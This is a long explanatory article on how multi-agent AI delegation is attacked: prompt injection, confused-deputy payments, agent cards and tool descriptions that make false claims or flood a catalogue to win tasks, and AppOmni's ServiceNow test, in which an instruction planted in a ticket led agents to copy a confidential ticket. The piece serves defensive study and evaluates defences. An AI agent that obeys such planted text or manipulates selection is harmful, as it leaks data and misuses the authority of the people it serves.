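# Social engineering and attacks on task delegation in multi-agent AI systems

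## How work is handed between agents and who can influence it

A multi-agent AI system, or agent swarm, is a group of AI agents that work on shared or linked tasks. Each agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, search or code execution, to complete a task. The agents split a job into parts, pass the parts to one another and assemble the results. Delegation means handing over a task or part of one. A system's delegation logic is the set of rules, model judgments and settings that decide which agent gets which part, and with what authority. An attacker who can influence that logic may gain the task, the data sent with it, or the use of another agent's powers. Many of the methods resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away access, money or information. People can also be victims when an attacker takes over an agent and uses it to mislead the person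 it works for.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines multi-agent systems to include both closed teams with a common purpose and open systems whose members may pursue competing goals. Its central claim is that interaction between agents creates threats that securing each agent individually cannot remove. For example, a flight-booking agent with no flaw of its own will still buy the wrong ticket if the agent directing it passes on a false instruction.

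### One work trip, five decisions

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that Google released in April 2025 to let agents find and call one another. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* introduces it with the field's stock example, travel. A user's assistant plans a trip abroad by calling separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. For a simpler case, suppose an employee asks her assistant to get her to a client meeting in Lisbon on 14 May, with two nights' stay, within the company's travel policy. The assistant acts as the orchestrator, the agent that splits a task and assigns the parts, and it needs only three other agents. Two outside companies run the flight agent and the hotel agent, and her employer runs an expenses agent that can charge the company card and file claims.

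The orchestrator first decides how to split the task, which determines what anyone can check later. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends handing over a part only when someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it further. For example, someone can verify that a flight lands before nine and costs under €300, but a request for a "suitable" hotel leaves the recipient room to interpret it. Vaguely defined subtasks cause trouble even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that at first gave its subagents short instructions about a semiconductor shortage. One subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools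 and sources, and boundaries.

The orchestrator then chooses an agent. It might use a fixed list, search a registry, or invite bids. A2A lets agents cooperate without exposing their internal logic, memory or tools, so the orchestrator has to rely on the capabilities each agent declares for itself in a file called an agent card. Tomašev and colleagues would add records of past work and digital certificates for particular skills, so that the choice doesn't depend only on agents' descriptions of themselves.

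The orchestrator must then decide what authority and data to pass on. The flight agent needs a name and perhaps a passport number. The hotel agent needs a name and two dates. Neither needs the employee's calendar or the company card. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation, a delegating agent passes on only the subset of its authority that the part requires, down to single operations such as reading certain rows of a table. Real products often grant permissions less precisely. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its coding agent, new teammates start with the lead agent's permission mode, with one exception, and the user can adjust an individual teammate only after it has started. If the lead runs with permission checks off, so does the whole team. In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*,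 Kolhe (2026) also observes that permissions often fail to narrow at each handover as they should, though Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity controls for agents.

The hotel agent now reports that it has reserved a room at €140 a night, and the orchestrator must decide whether to accept the result. It can look up a confirmation number, but it can't easily tell whether the hotel agent passed over a cheaper room because the hotel it chose pays commission. Tomašev and colleagues list several kinds of check: direct inspection, an outside auditor, cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly, and agreement among several agents. All of these are harder when the hotel agent has quietly handed part of the job to a fourth agent, because the orchestrator has no relationship with that agent and depends on the hotel agent's report of its work. The orchestrator also has to read the result,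 which is itself text, in order to judge it, and this matters in several of the attacks described later.

Designers must also decide when an agent should ask the user. Buying a non-refundable ticket is a good time to ask, and Tomašev and colleagues want explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. Designers therefore limit the number of requests, and choosing which ones to send is part of the delegation logic. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate's permission requests appear in the lead session, where the user answers them. A teammate's plan gets automatic approval on arrival, without review by the lead agent, but the edits and commands that follow still go through the ordinary permission checks.

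The employee finally receives a short message with a flight number, a hotel address and a total. The message resulted from perhaps a dozen decisions of these five kinds, and she saw one or two of them.

### Orchestrators, task boards and chains

In the trip example so far, one agent plans everything. The advantage of a central orchestrator is that it sees the whole job, can compare results and can send work back. But Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* that it also needs an accurate picture of what every other agent can do, which is often unrealistic, and that it has no clear way to choose between agents whose skills overlap. The orchestrator is also a single point of failure, because anyone who corrupts the information it plans from can redirect every part of the trip at once.

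Salemi and colleagues prefer a shared task board, an idea from 1980s AI systems, where it was called a "blackboard". The main agent posts a request, such as a room in Lisbon for two nights within a given budget, without addressing it to a particular helper. Each helper decides whether it can contribute and, if so, writes an answer, which the main agent may use or ignore. In their design, the answers go to a separate board that only the main agent reads, so that helpers do not influence one another. Claude Code's teams mix the two approaches, since the lead agent can assign a task or a teammate can claim the next free one. With a board, the main agent does not need to know about every helper, but a dishonest agent on the board can read the requests and volunteer for tasks without waiting to be chosen.

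Hop-by-hop delegation has no planner. Each agent does the part it can and chooses who gets the rest, until one judges the job complete and replies to the user. The flight agent would book the flight and pass the rest of the trip to a hotel agent, which might in turn pick another agent to handle the expenses. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) write that this suits agents with separate owners because it involves little planning overhead and no common controller. But no agent sees the whole route, so a bad handoff is hard to notice and even harder to trace to the agent responsible. They also describe systems in which agents negotiate or debate how to divide the work. These systems are more resistant to a single bad agent because no one agent controls the outcome, but they take considerable time and computation.

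### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

All three arrangements rely on language models reading text, so all are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction comes from whoever supplies outside material, such as a web page or an email. Delegation creates more openings for indirect injection because agents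 read each other's output, and Chhabra and colleagues note that an injection can spread from agent to agent this way.

Databases once had a similar problem, known as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved it by fixing the command in advance and leaving marked slots for data, which the database engine never executes. A language model has no equivalent of these slots. It receives a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. The orchestrator's standing instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's hotel review all arrive in that sequence in the same form.

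Developers label each part of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes prompt injection as low-privilege content that takes over the authority of a higher-privilege role. But the labels are themselves text for the model to weigh. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary". Even if a model nearly always respects them, an attacker can keep rewording a failed attempt. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

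Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can misdirect an agent that follows no outside instructions. For example, a hotel agent that obeys only its user may book the wrong hotel if a listing gives the wrong price. Delegation depends on many pieces of information like this, including ratings, declared skills and reports that a task is finished.

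### The confused deputy

The more a misled agent can do, the more harm it can cause. A confused deputy, a concept older than language models, is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing data with debugging output.

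Hardy blamed the fault on the compiler having authority from two sources, its owner and its user, with no way to specify which authority it was using. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write debugging output, so it would not overwrite the billing file.

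The expenses agent is in the same position as the compiler. The hotel agent cannot charge the company card, but it can write in its reply that the booking requires a €900 deposit. If the orchestrator takes this as part of the job and forwards it, the expenses agent pays. A permission check at each step would pass, since the orchestrator is allowed to request payments and the expenses agent is allowed to make them.

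David C argues that a language model is in a worse position than the compiler because it is an "inherently confusable" deputy that no redesign of this kind fully fixes. The post recommends setting limits in ordinary code outside the model. One such rule, taken from an online discussion, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An orchestrator that had just read the hotel agent's reply could then no longer trigger payments. The rule is attractively simple, but it restricts what people want travel assistants to do, which is to read what outsiders send and then act on it.

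### Where the attacker stands

At minimum, an attacker must be able to write something an agent will read, such as a hotel description, a review, an email or a calendar invitation. An attacker with only this ability has no account in the system and may not know which agents will read the text. They get one message in and see nothing back unless they can induce an agent to send something out.

The operator of an outside agent is in a stronger position. Whoever runs the hotel agent routinely receives the employee's name and dates, and writes a reply that the orchestrator is expecting. Tomašev and colleagues list several things a malicious agent in this position can do, including stealing the data, returning subtly corrupted results, running up costs, and delivering good work with a hidden flaw for later use. An outside agent may also hand out work. It can send harmless-looking tasks to probe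 another agent's defences, or split an illicit project into pieces so small that each looks innocent to the agent that performs it.

Finally, the attacker may control a member of the system itself. Laws and colleagues describe what a compromised agent can see and do in a hop-by-hop system. It sees who the other agents are, what skills they advertise, the user's original task, and any intermediate results that reach it. It does not see the other agents' internal state or the messages they exchange among themselves. It can send any message and can ignore or delay a task, but it cannot forge messages from others. The agent may have been hostile from the day it joined, or it may have been honest until an outside attacker took it over through an injection, for example in a hotel review.

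### Claims of authority, competence and urgency

Early prompt injections were blunt commands, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly look like social engineering, with a plausible business setting and an assurance that the assistant has full authorisation. The company compares an agent to a customer-service worker who acts for an employer while strangers try to mislead them, sometimes with threats or a false story about a missing refund. A filter on incoming messages then has to detect lies, often without the context that would expose them. Employers do not expect staff to spot every liar, so they also cap the refunds each worker can grant. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* goes further and classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering.

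The comparison holds up well for delegation because many handovers depend on claims that the receiving agent cannot easily check. The most obvious are claims of authority, such as a message that the finance department has already approved the deposit, which is easy to write. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience so steep that juniors stop questioning seniors. They suggest that agents may be similarly slow to challenge a request because they tend to please and to follow instructions. They add that each agent carries out a range of instructions without scrutiny as long as no safety rule is triggered, so a slightly wrong request can pass through many agents in a long chain. Anthropic has partly addressed this in Claude Code's teams. The software tells the receiving agent that a message came from another agent and not from the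 user, and no agent can give consent on the user's behalf. In one operating mode, a classifier also treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted.

Claims of competence influence which agent is chosen, as when a hotel agent presents itself as the specialist in corporate rates. Urgency discourages checking. A fare that supposedly expires in four minutes gives an agent a reason to skip getting a second quotation, and perhaps to skip asking the employee. Tomašev and colleagues accept that urgent situations call for immediate, prepared responses, while calmer ones leave time to reassign the work. This is sensible engineering, but it also gives an attacker a motive to invent a deadline.

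The employee can be deceived by the same claims, and in one respect she is more vulnerable than an office worker with a suspicious email, because the warning would normally come from her assistant. If the attacker controls the assistant, the request to confirm a €900 deposit arrives in the assistant's usual words, with whatever reasons the attacker supplied.

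## False self-descriptions that win an agent the task

Suppose the orchestrator for the Lisbon trip has several hotel agents to choose from. Under A2A, it compares their agent cards, which each operator writes for its own agent. An operator can therefore get the booking, along with the employee's name and dates, by making false claims on the card without improving the agent. This can work even when the orchestrator reads the cards as the protocol intends.

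### How a card reaches the orchestrator

An agent card is a small file in JSON, a text format made up of labelled fields. Version 1.0 of A2A defines fourteen fields, eight of them mandatory (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, *We Have All the Cards*, 2026). Most hold technical settings, such as the address to call and the formats the agent accepts. Four can contain ordinary prose: the agent's name, its description, the organisation behind it, and its list of skills, where each skill has a description and sample requests. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation" because a routing agent reads the skills when it decides where to send work.

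The orchestrator first has to find the cards, and the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to do this. If the orchestrator knows a hotel company's domain, it can request the card from a fixed location on that domain. It can also search a registry, a catalogue of cards, for agents with a hotel-booking skill. Alternatively, a developer can enter a known agent's details in advance. The protocol doesn't define how registries admit cards, so each registry's operator sets the standard.

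The orchestrator's software then downloads the cards, usually without logging in. Ghumare advises developers to keep the card public even though the agent requires authentication, because a new client cannot discover an agent without reading its card. The software places the cards' prose fields next to the employee's request in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model picks an agent, and the software sends the task to the address on that agent's card.

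Guirao Aguilera and colleagues say the danger arises when the text of an outside agent's card is copied into the delegating agent's instructions, because the model then reasons from outside text that no person has reviewed. Cohen, in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, calls this practice a backdoor for attacks. The A2A specification requires cards to have the right fields in the right format but gives no guidance on judging whether to trust a card.

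An orchestrator still relies on an agent's own card for information about what the agent can do, although other parts of the protocol have changed since its launch in 2025. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. According to Ghumare, almost every field-level detail in the 2025 guides is now wrong, including the card's file name.

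### A currency question

*Agent In the Middle*, from the security company LevelBlue, describes a simple test of a false agent card. A tester on the company's SpiderLabs team set up four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather, and one converted currencies. The fourth, RogueAgent, had a description containing exaggerated claims that it did everything well and an instruction always to pick it. A host model, acting as orchestrator, had instructions to choose the most appropriate agent from the cards. The tester asked the host model what one pound was worth in dollars.

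The host chose RogueAgent, although in its written reasoning it recognised the currency converter as directly relevant and, near the end, described it as the most appropriate agent. It preferred RogueAgent because that agent supposedly gave every task priority and offered broader coverage. RogueAgent's description combined a false claim of competence with a plain instruction, and the host referred to both in its reasoning, so the test can't separate their effects.

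An attacker who takes over one minor agent in a company's system sees only the tasks sent to that agent. By rewriting the agent's card, the attacker can draw in tasks meant for other agents, along with their data. LevelBlue compares this to ARP spoofing, an older method of making computers on a local network send their traffic through the attacker's machine. The rogue agent can also return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate that might go unnoticed and still change a later payment.

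The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. LevelBlue reports one run, with one question and one unnamed model, and the dummy agents returned fixed replies. A different model, or the same model on a second attempt, might have chosen the currency converter.

### How far a description moves the choice

Researchers have taken more measurements of a closely related problem, in which a single agent chooses between tools. A tool is a function, such as a weather lookup, that the agent calls with specified inputs. Unlike a remote agent, it need not reason or delegate. But the model chooses a tool largely by reading the name and description its supplier wrote, much as an orchestrator reads agents' cards.

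Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, describe the choice with a simple model:

chosen tool = the tool *t* with the highest value of S(*q*, *O*, *P*, Meta(*t*))

Here *q* is the user's request, *O* is what the agent has observed so far, *P* is its standing instructions, and Meta(*t*) is the tool's name, description and list of inputs. *S* is an implicit score that represents the model's inclination to use a tool in that situation. The attacker can change only the metadata of their own tool. That can be enough, because the formula has no term for how well the tool works, and the tool with the highest score gets the whole task, even if its lead is small.

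A model's choices vary from one request to another, so researchers estimate the effect with a selection rate, the share of requests for which the agent picks a given tool. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of selection rates before and after manipulation. It covers ten kinds of task, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five suitable real tools and 100 requests for each. With five tools to choose from, the agent should pick the average tool for about 20% of requests.

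In their attack, also called ToolTweak, a model writes a new name and description for the attacker's tool, receives the share of requests for which the agent chose the tool, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Sneh and colleagues compared this with adding the same fixed text to every target tool's description. The text claimed that the tool was superior, popular and endorsed, and advised using it whenever possible. They also tested a defence in which a model rewrites all the descriptions in neutral language before the agent sees them. The table gives the average selection rates, in per cent.

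| Model choosing the tool | No manipulation | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, neutral rewriting | Fixed boast | Fixed boast, neutral rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20 | 82 | 49 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19 | 49 | 30 | 56 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19 | 74 | 63 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 51 | 33 | 89 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 34 | 27 | 38 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 46 | 34 | 61 | 33 |

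The fixed boast beat ToolTweak's optimised descriptions on five of the six models, even though the ToolTweak figures are each tool's best result over the rounds. An attacker who writes boastful advertising copy may therefore do as well as one who runs an elaborate search. ToolTweak reached a selection rate of around 60% even when the attacker saw neither users' requests nor competing tools, compared with around 80% with full knowledge.

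Rewriting descriptions in neutral language removed most of the advantage gained by boasting but worked less well against ToolTweak, probably because ToolTweak's biased statements look factual. When the attacker optimised against the rewritten descriptions, the selection rate recovered to 60% on DeepSeek and 68% on GPT-OSS. The defence also does not change tool names, which can affect selection. In one comparison, two tools that were identical except for a 1 or 2 at the end of their names had drastically different selection rates.

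Mo and colleagues tested whether a malicious tool could get agents to disclose private data. Each simulated agent held a fictional person's details, including an address and phone number, with instructions not to disclose them. The attacker's tool took such details as inputs. If the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the agent called the malicious tool in 81% to 95% of attempts, depending on the model. Without that knowledge, the rate ranged from 23% on GPT-4o-mini to 83% on Gemma 3. Once an agent had called the tool, it nearly always handed over the details. When the attacker had that knowledge, the agent also completed the user's original task in at least 86% of runs, so the user would often have had no reason to complain.

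These rates are high, but Mo and colleagues don't report how often the agents would have called the same tool with an ordinary description, so the increase is unknown. The attack didn't depend heavily on their iterative optimisation method. Descriptions that a model wrote from a suitable prompt, without that method, succeeded in 72% to 90% of attempts in the informed setting. A warning in the agent's instructions to reject suspicious tools lowered the optimised attack's success by less than seven percentage points in that setting, but by up to 22 points when the attacker lacked inside knowledge.

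### Getting onto the shortlist

Both of those studies showed the attacker's tool directly to the model. A large catalogue of tools won't fit in a model's context, so many systems first make a shortlist. Retrieval software converts the request and every tool description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then passes on the few descriptions closest to the request. In these systems, a false description must resemble the request closely enough to be shortlisted, then get the model to select it.

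Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, wrote malicious tool descriptions in two parts, one for each step of tool selection. The first part describes a function in terms close to what users are likely to ask, and the second steers the model's choice. In a test of one task, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 5% of requests with the first part alone, 63% with the second alone, and 99% with both.

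Shi and colleagues tested eight models on a catalogue of 199 tools. Without an attack, the models chose a correct tool 98% to 100% of the time. With one malicious tool in the catalogue, they chose it 79% to 100% of the time. In a larger catalogue of 9,650 tools, models chose a correct tool 87% to 98% of the time before the attack, and the malicious tool 70% to 96% of the time during it. The researchers developed the malicious tools' descriptions on substitute systems, without access to the target's retriever, model or catalogue. When the description was just an order to output the malicious tool's name, models chose that tool for only 4% of requests in the smaller catalogue. Such an order doesn't resemble a user's request, so the tool rarely reaches the shortlist.

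The three tool-selection studies date from 2025 and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. More recently, Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, tested an attacker who plants many tools rather than making one especially appealing. The tools' descriptions are spread out to cover the ways users might phrase a request, so the planted tools fill the shortlist and push out legitimate ones. In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, the attacker planted 145 on average, about 1.2% of the catalogue's size. The planted tools took all five places on the shortlist for 91% of requests, and the agent chose one of them about 95% of the time, including when it ran on GPT-5-mini.

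A more sceptical model would help little here, because it can't choose an honest tool that it is never shown. At best, it could decline to use any tool. Jawad and Brunel also reran the two attacks from Mo's and Sneh's teams on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and recorded success rates of 72% to 90%. They planted ten or thirty malicious tools in the 199-tool catalogue, which made the attacks easier than they would be with a single tool. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their success rates shouldn't be read as estimates for those models.

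Jawad and Brunel then tried six defences against an attack that succeeded 85% of the time with 100 planted tools. A filter for prompt injection had no effect, since the descriptions contained no instructions. Ranking tools partly by reputation reduced success to 69%. The best defence, limiting each publisher to two places on the shortlist, cut success to 41%. But all the planted tools in that test came from one account. An attacker with several accounts could evade the limit, and many open catalogues require only a free account or a cheap domain.

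Agent cards have been tested less than tool descriptions. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) showed models one genuine card among ten altered copies and counted an attack as successful when the model failed to identify the genuine one. The models failed about 82% of the time on average, only a little better than the 91% failure rate of random guessing. But this test doesn't measure how strongly a boast attracts work. The tool studies are a better guide to that, although a remote agent's card may contain more information than a tool's description.

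### What real cards contain

In a November 2026 study, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched for manipulated cards in actual use. They requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two annotators independently labelled each card and agreed on 300. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, the final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

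This population is small and early, and the probe would not have found cards in private registries. The annotators also judged only the wording of each card, so a malicious agent with a modest, plausible card would count as benign, and an honest agent whose card used exaggerated marketing language might count as suspicious.

The malicious card belonged to Einstein, a blockchain analytics agent. Its description advertised 94.7% accuracy and stated that, for recommendations in its field, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The sentence contains no direct command. On a web page for human readers it would pass as clumsy advertising, and its author may have intended nothing worse. The annotators labelled the card malicious because an orchestrator might treat the sentence as a rule about how to choose. The study didn't test whether any orchestrator did. Sneh and colleagues compare such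 persuasion to search engine optimisation, in which website owners adjust their pages to appear higher in search results, and the comparison fits the Einstein card well. For now, the survey offers much better evidence that operators advertise to models than that criminals use cards to steal.

From the survey and earlier research, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues drew up a list of ten attack types with three aims:

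- **Winning the choice.** The card may give the orchestrator explicit instructions, or influence its ranking with boasts and unsupported figures. It may also address an automated checker and ask for a favourable verdict.
- **Misrepresenting what the agent can do.** A skill may do something other than what its description promises. Several skills may look harmless separately but allow more when combined, as when one reads a calendar and another sends messages. Or a skill may have nothing to do with the agent's stated purpose, such as a weather assistant that offers cryptocurrency transactions.
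- **Avoiding detection.** An attacker can substitute characters that look like ordinary letters, bury an instruction in a mass of harmless text, disguise where an address leads, or leave fields missing or contradictory.

### Checking a card before the choice

SECCARD, a proposed defence, examines each card before an orchestrator uses it. Its first layer only checks the format and rejects cards that lack mandatory fields. Cards that pass go through two further checks.

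One detector applies fixed rules in ordinary code. It converts look-alike characters to normal letters, then searches for commands, superlatives, references to passwords or money transfers, strange addresses, invisible characters and excessive length. It also compares the words used in the skills with those in the description, to catch mismatches such as the weather assistant that deals in cryptocurrency. Each warning sign adds points, and a card is rated suspicious at three points and malicious at eight. Text in the card can't override these rules, but the code doesn't interpret what the text means. It rated the Einstein card as only suspicious.

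The other check uses a language model as a judge, and the judges classified the Einstein sentence as an attempt to influence selection. The judge receives the card between markers that label it as untrusted, and runs as a separate model instance without tools or memory. A successful prompt injection therefore can't make the judge send an email or make a payment, but it can still make the judge return the wrong verdict and let the card through. Under SECCARD, each operator decides how to combine the two checks and what to do with a suspicious card.

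Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested the judge on its own. In the first experiment, they took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten altered versions of each, one for every attack type. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards (its recall) and wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards, a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

The second experiment used 260 artificial cards written by another model. Nine models judged them with the same instructions, with recall ranging from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. The differences were particularly large for boasts and other attempts to influence ranking. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of those, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and two of the small models caught 17%. An operator who installs SECCARD with a cheap judge may get very little protection against the kind of manipulation that worked well in the tool studies.

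These results also don't show how many attacks SECCARD would prevent, because the experiments measured whether a judge recognised manipulated text, with no orchestrator choosing between the cards. Some of the cards the judge missed might not have influenced an orchestrator anyway. But the attackers didn't revise their cards after a rejection, as a real attacker could.

### Why a good detector still raises false alarms

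In the experiment with altered cards, manipulated cards outnumbered benign ones by ten to one. GPT-5.5 caught 582 of the 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one benign card, so almost every flag was correct. In real catalogues, benign cards outnumber manipulated ones, so a smaller share of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues grouped the 310 real cards into 28 untrusted cards (the 27 suspicious ones and the malicious one) and 282 benign cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the untrusted cards, a recall of 89.3%, and 14 of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 5.0%. About 36% of its 39 flags were therefore on cards that the annotators considered benign.

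The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of cards that are untrustworthy, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. In the survey *p* was about 9%. If it were 1%, the same judge would examine 10,000 cards, catch about 89 of the 100 bad ones, and wrongly flag about 500 of the rest. Only some 15% of its flags would then be correct. The judge would be no worse than before, but bad cards would be rarer.

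Other judges make different trade-offs. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrusted cards but also flagged 129 benign ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed five untrusted cards and flagged only two benign ones. Which is preferable depends on how flags are handled. An operator might accept many false alarms if a person reviews each flagged card, at least until alarm fatigue sets in. But if a flag automatically excludes the agent, an honest hotel company loses bookings with each false alarm.

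### What a signature proves

A2A cards also have an optional field for a cryptographic signature. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) explains how signing works in Kagenti, a system for managing agents. Software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and then signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher's system holds. The signature comes with a certificate that links the key to the publisher's identity. Anyone who receives the card can check the certificate and the signature, and the check fails if an attacker has altered even one character of the card's content since signing.

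This prevents an intruder on the network from replacing the hotel agent's address with another one. A copy of a well-known company's card won't carry that company's valid signature, so an orchestrator that requires that signature can reject the copy. Kagenti also checks that the program serving the card is the one its operator approved for that purpose. Red Hat acknowledges that if an attacker alters the card earlier, in the system that builds the software, the legitimate program will serve and sign the altered version.

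The signature proves who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. Red Hat compares an agent card to a business card, since anyone can print one that claims they are a doctor. An operator who falsely describes a hotel agent as the specialist in corporate rates can still sign that description with a valid key. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat signatures and checks on the text as complementary.

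Signatures still help indirectly, because other defences depend on reliable identities. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to record agents' past work needs a way to tie each record to the right agent. The limit on places per publisher that Jawad and Brunel tested works only if publishers can't easily create new identities. Signatures alone don't ensure that, because an attacker may be able to obtain several keys as easily as several accounts. The registry or the certificate issuer has to make each new identity difficult or expensive to obtain.

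Some false self-descriptions cannot be detected by reading an agent's card or checking its signature. Li and colleagues built agents that declared only harmless skills but had other, undeclared ones, and placed one in each of their test systems for travel, healthcare and finance. The systems did not detect the undeclared skills in any trial, and their scores on ordinary tasks fell, from 0.853 to 0.682 in the travel system. They recommend that applications also monitor what an agent does once it has the task and flag anything inconsistent with its card.

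## A weak agent that recruits a stronger one

Work can also reach the wrong agent when every agent describes itself honestly. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents that read and update the records in those systems. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a test of an attack that required only the ability to file a help-desk ticket. The user got one of these agents to recruit a more powerful one, which then copied a confidential ticket on the user's behalf.

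### How Now Assist agents find each other

Now Assist agents can cooperate even if no developer has put them in a workflow together. When an agent can't complete a request alone, the system looks for another agent that can help. Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research at the time, identified three conditions for this cooperation, all of which held by default.

The language model behind the agents must support agent discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model, the default, or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it. The agents must also belong to the same team. The software automatically groups agents that a customer deploys to the same chatbot into a team, often without users realising it. Each agent must also be marked as discoverable, a setting the software turns on when someone publishes the agent.

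Two components then work in the background, and Costello writes that most administrators don't know they exist. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks to them. When it needs an agent for a task, the second component, the Orchestrator, looks for the most suitable one, searching only the discoverable agents on the team attached to the channel where the conversation began. Together, they do what a single orchestrator did in the Lisbon example.

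ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents this arrangement as a benefit because an agent in difficulty can ask the Orchestrator for help and tasks can pass smoothly between agents. But it also means that a message to an agent can have effects beyond what that agent's own tools allow, so an attacker who misleads the weakest agent on a team may gain the use of the strongest.

### The ticket test

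Costello deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One of them, supplied by ServiceNow, reads and summarises incident tickets so that the help desk can categorise them. Another, also supplied by ServiceNow, can read, create and update records, including tickets, in any of the platform's task tables.

Costello then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions for AI agents in the description field. The instructions presented copying a specific restricted ticket as a necessary part of processing this one, and suggested that other agents might help. He kept ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on throughout.

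The text planted in the new ticket's description had no effect until the administrator asked the summarising agent to deal with the ticket. The agent read the text and treated it as part of its job. It could not edit records, so the system brought in the record-management agent, which read the restricted ticket and pasted its contents into the new one. The low-privileged user owned the new ticket and could now read the confidential text.

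AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores text in a system, and it takes effect later, when an agent working for someone else reads it. This is a form of indirect injection, but the delay gives the attacker an advantage because the reader may have far more access than the writer. Costello considers an agent particularly susceptible if its task involves reading a field that someone other than its user filled in, as much help desk work does.

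In other tests, Costello used more complex text to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, he also got agents to email the contents of records outside the system. The possible damage depends on the tools the team's agents have.

AppOmni's account establishes that the attack worked, but gives no success rate, number of attempts or model version. The company also sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of behaviour. The three discovery settings were not enough by themselves for the attack to work. Costello writes that these attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without asking anyone for approval, and he doesn't report whether the record-management tools were set that way by default. In January 2026, AppOmni described a ServiceNow-supplied agent with the same name that did ask for confirmation before it created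 a record. The default settings therefore explain how the agents found each other, but perhaps not why the copying went ahead without the administrator's approval.

### Whose privileges the agents used

Access control lists, which are rules about who can open or change which records, blocked the low-privileged user's attempt to open the restricted ticket directly. They also worked as designed during the attack. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, so the platform checked each request against the administrator's permissions. The administrator could read the restricted ticket and edit the new one, so both requests passed. The platform did not check whether the instruction came from someone who could read the restricted ticket.

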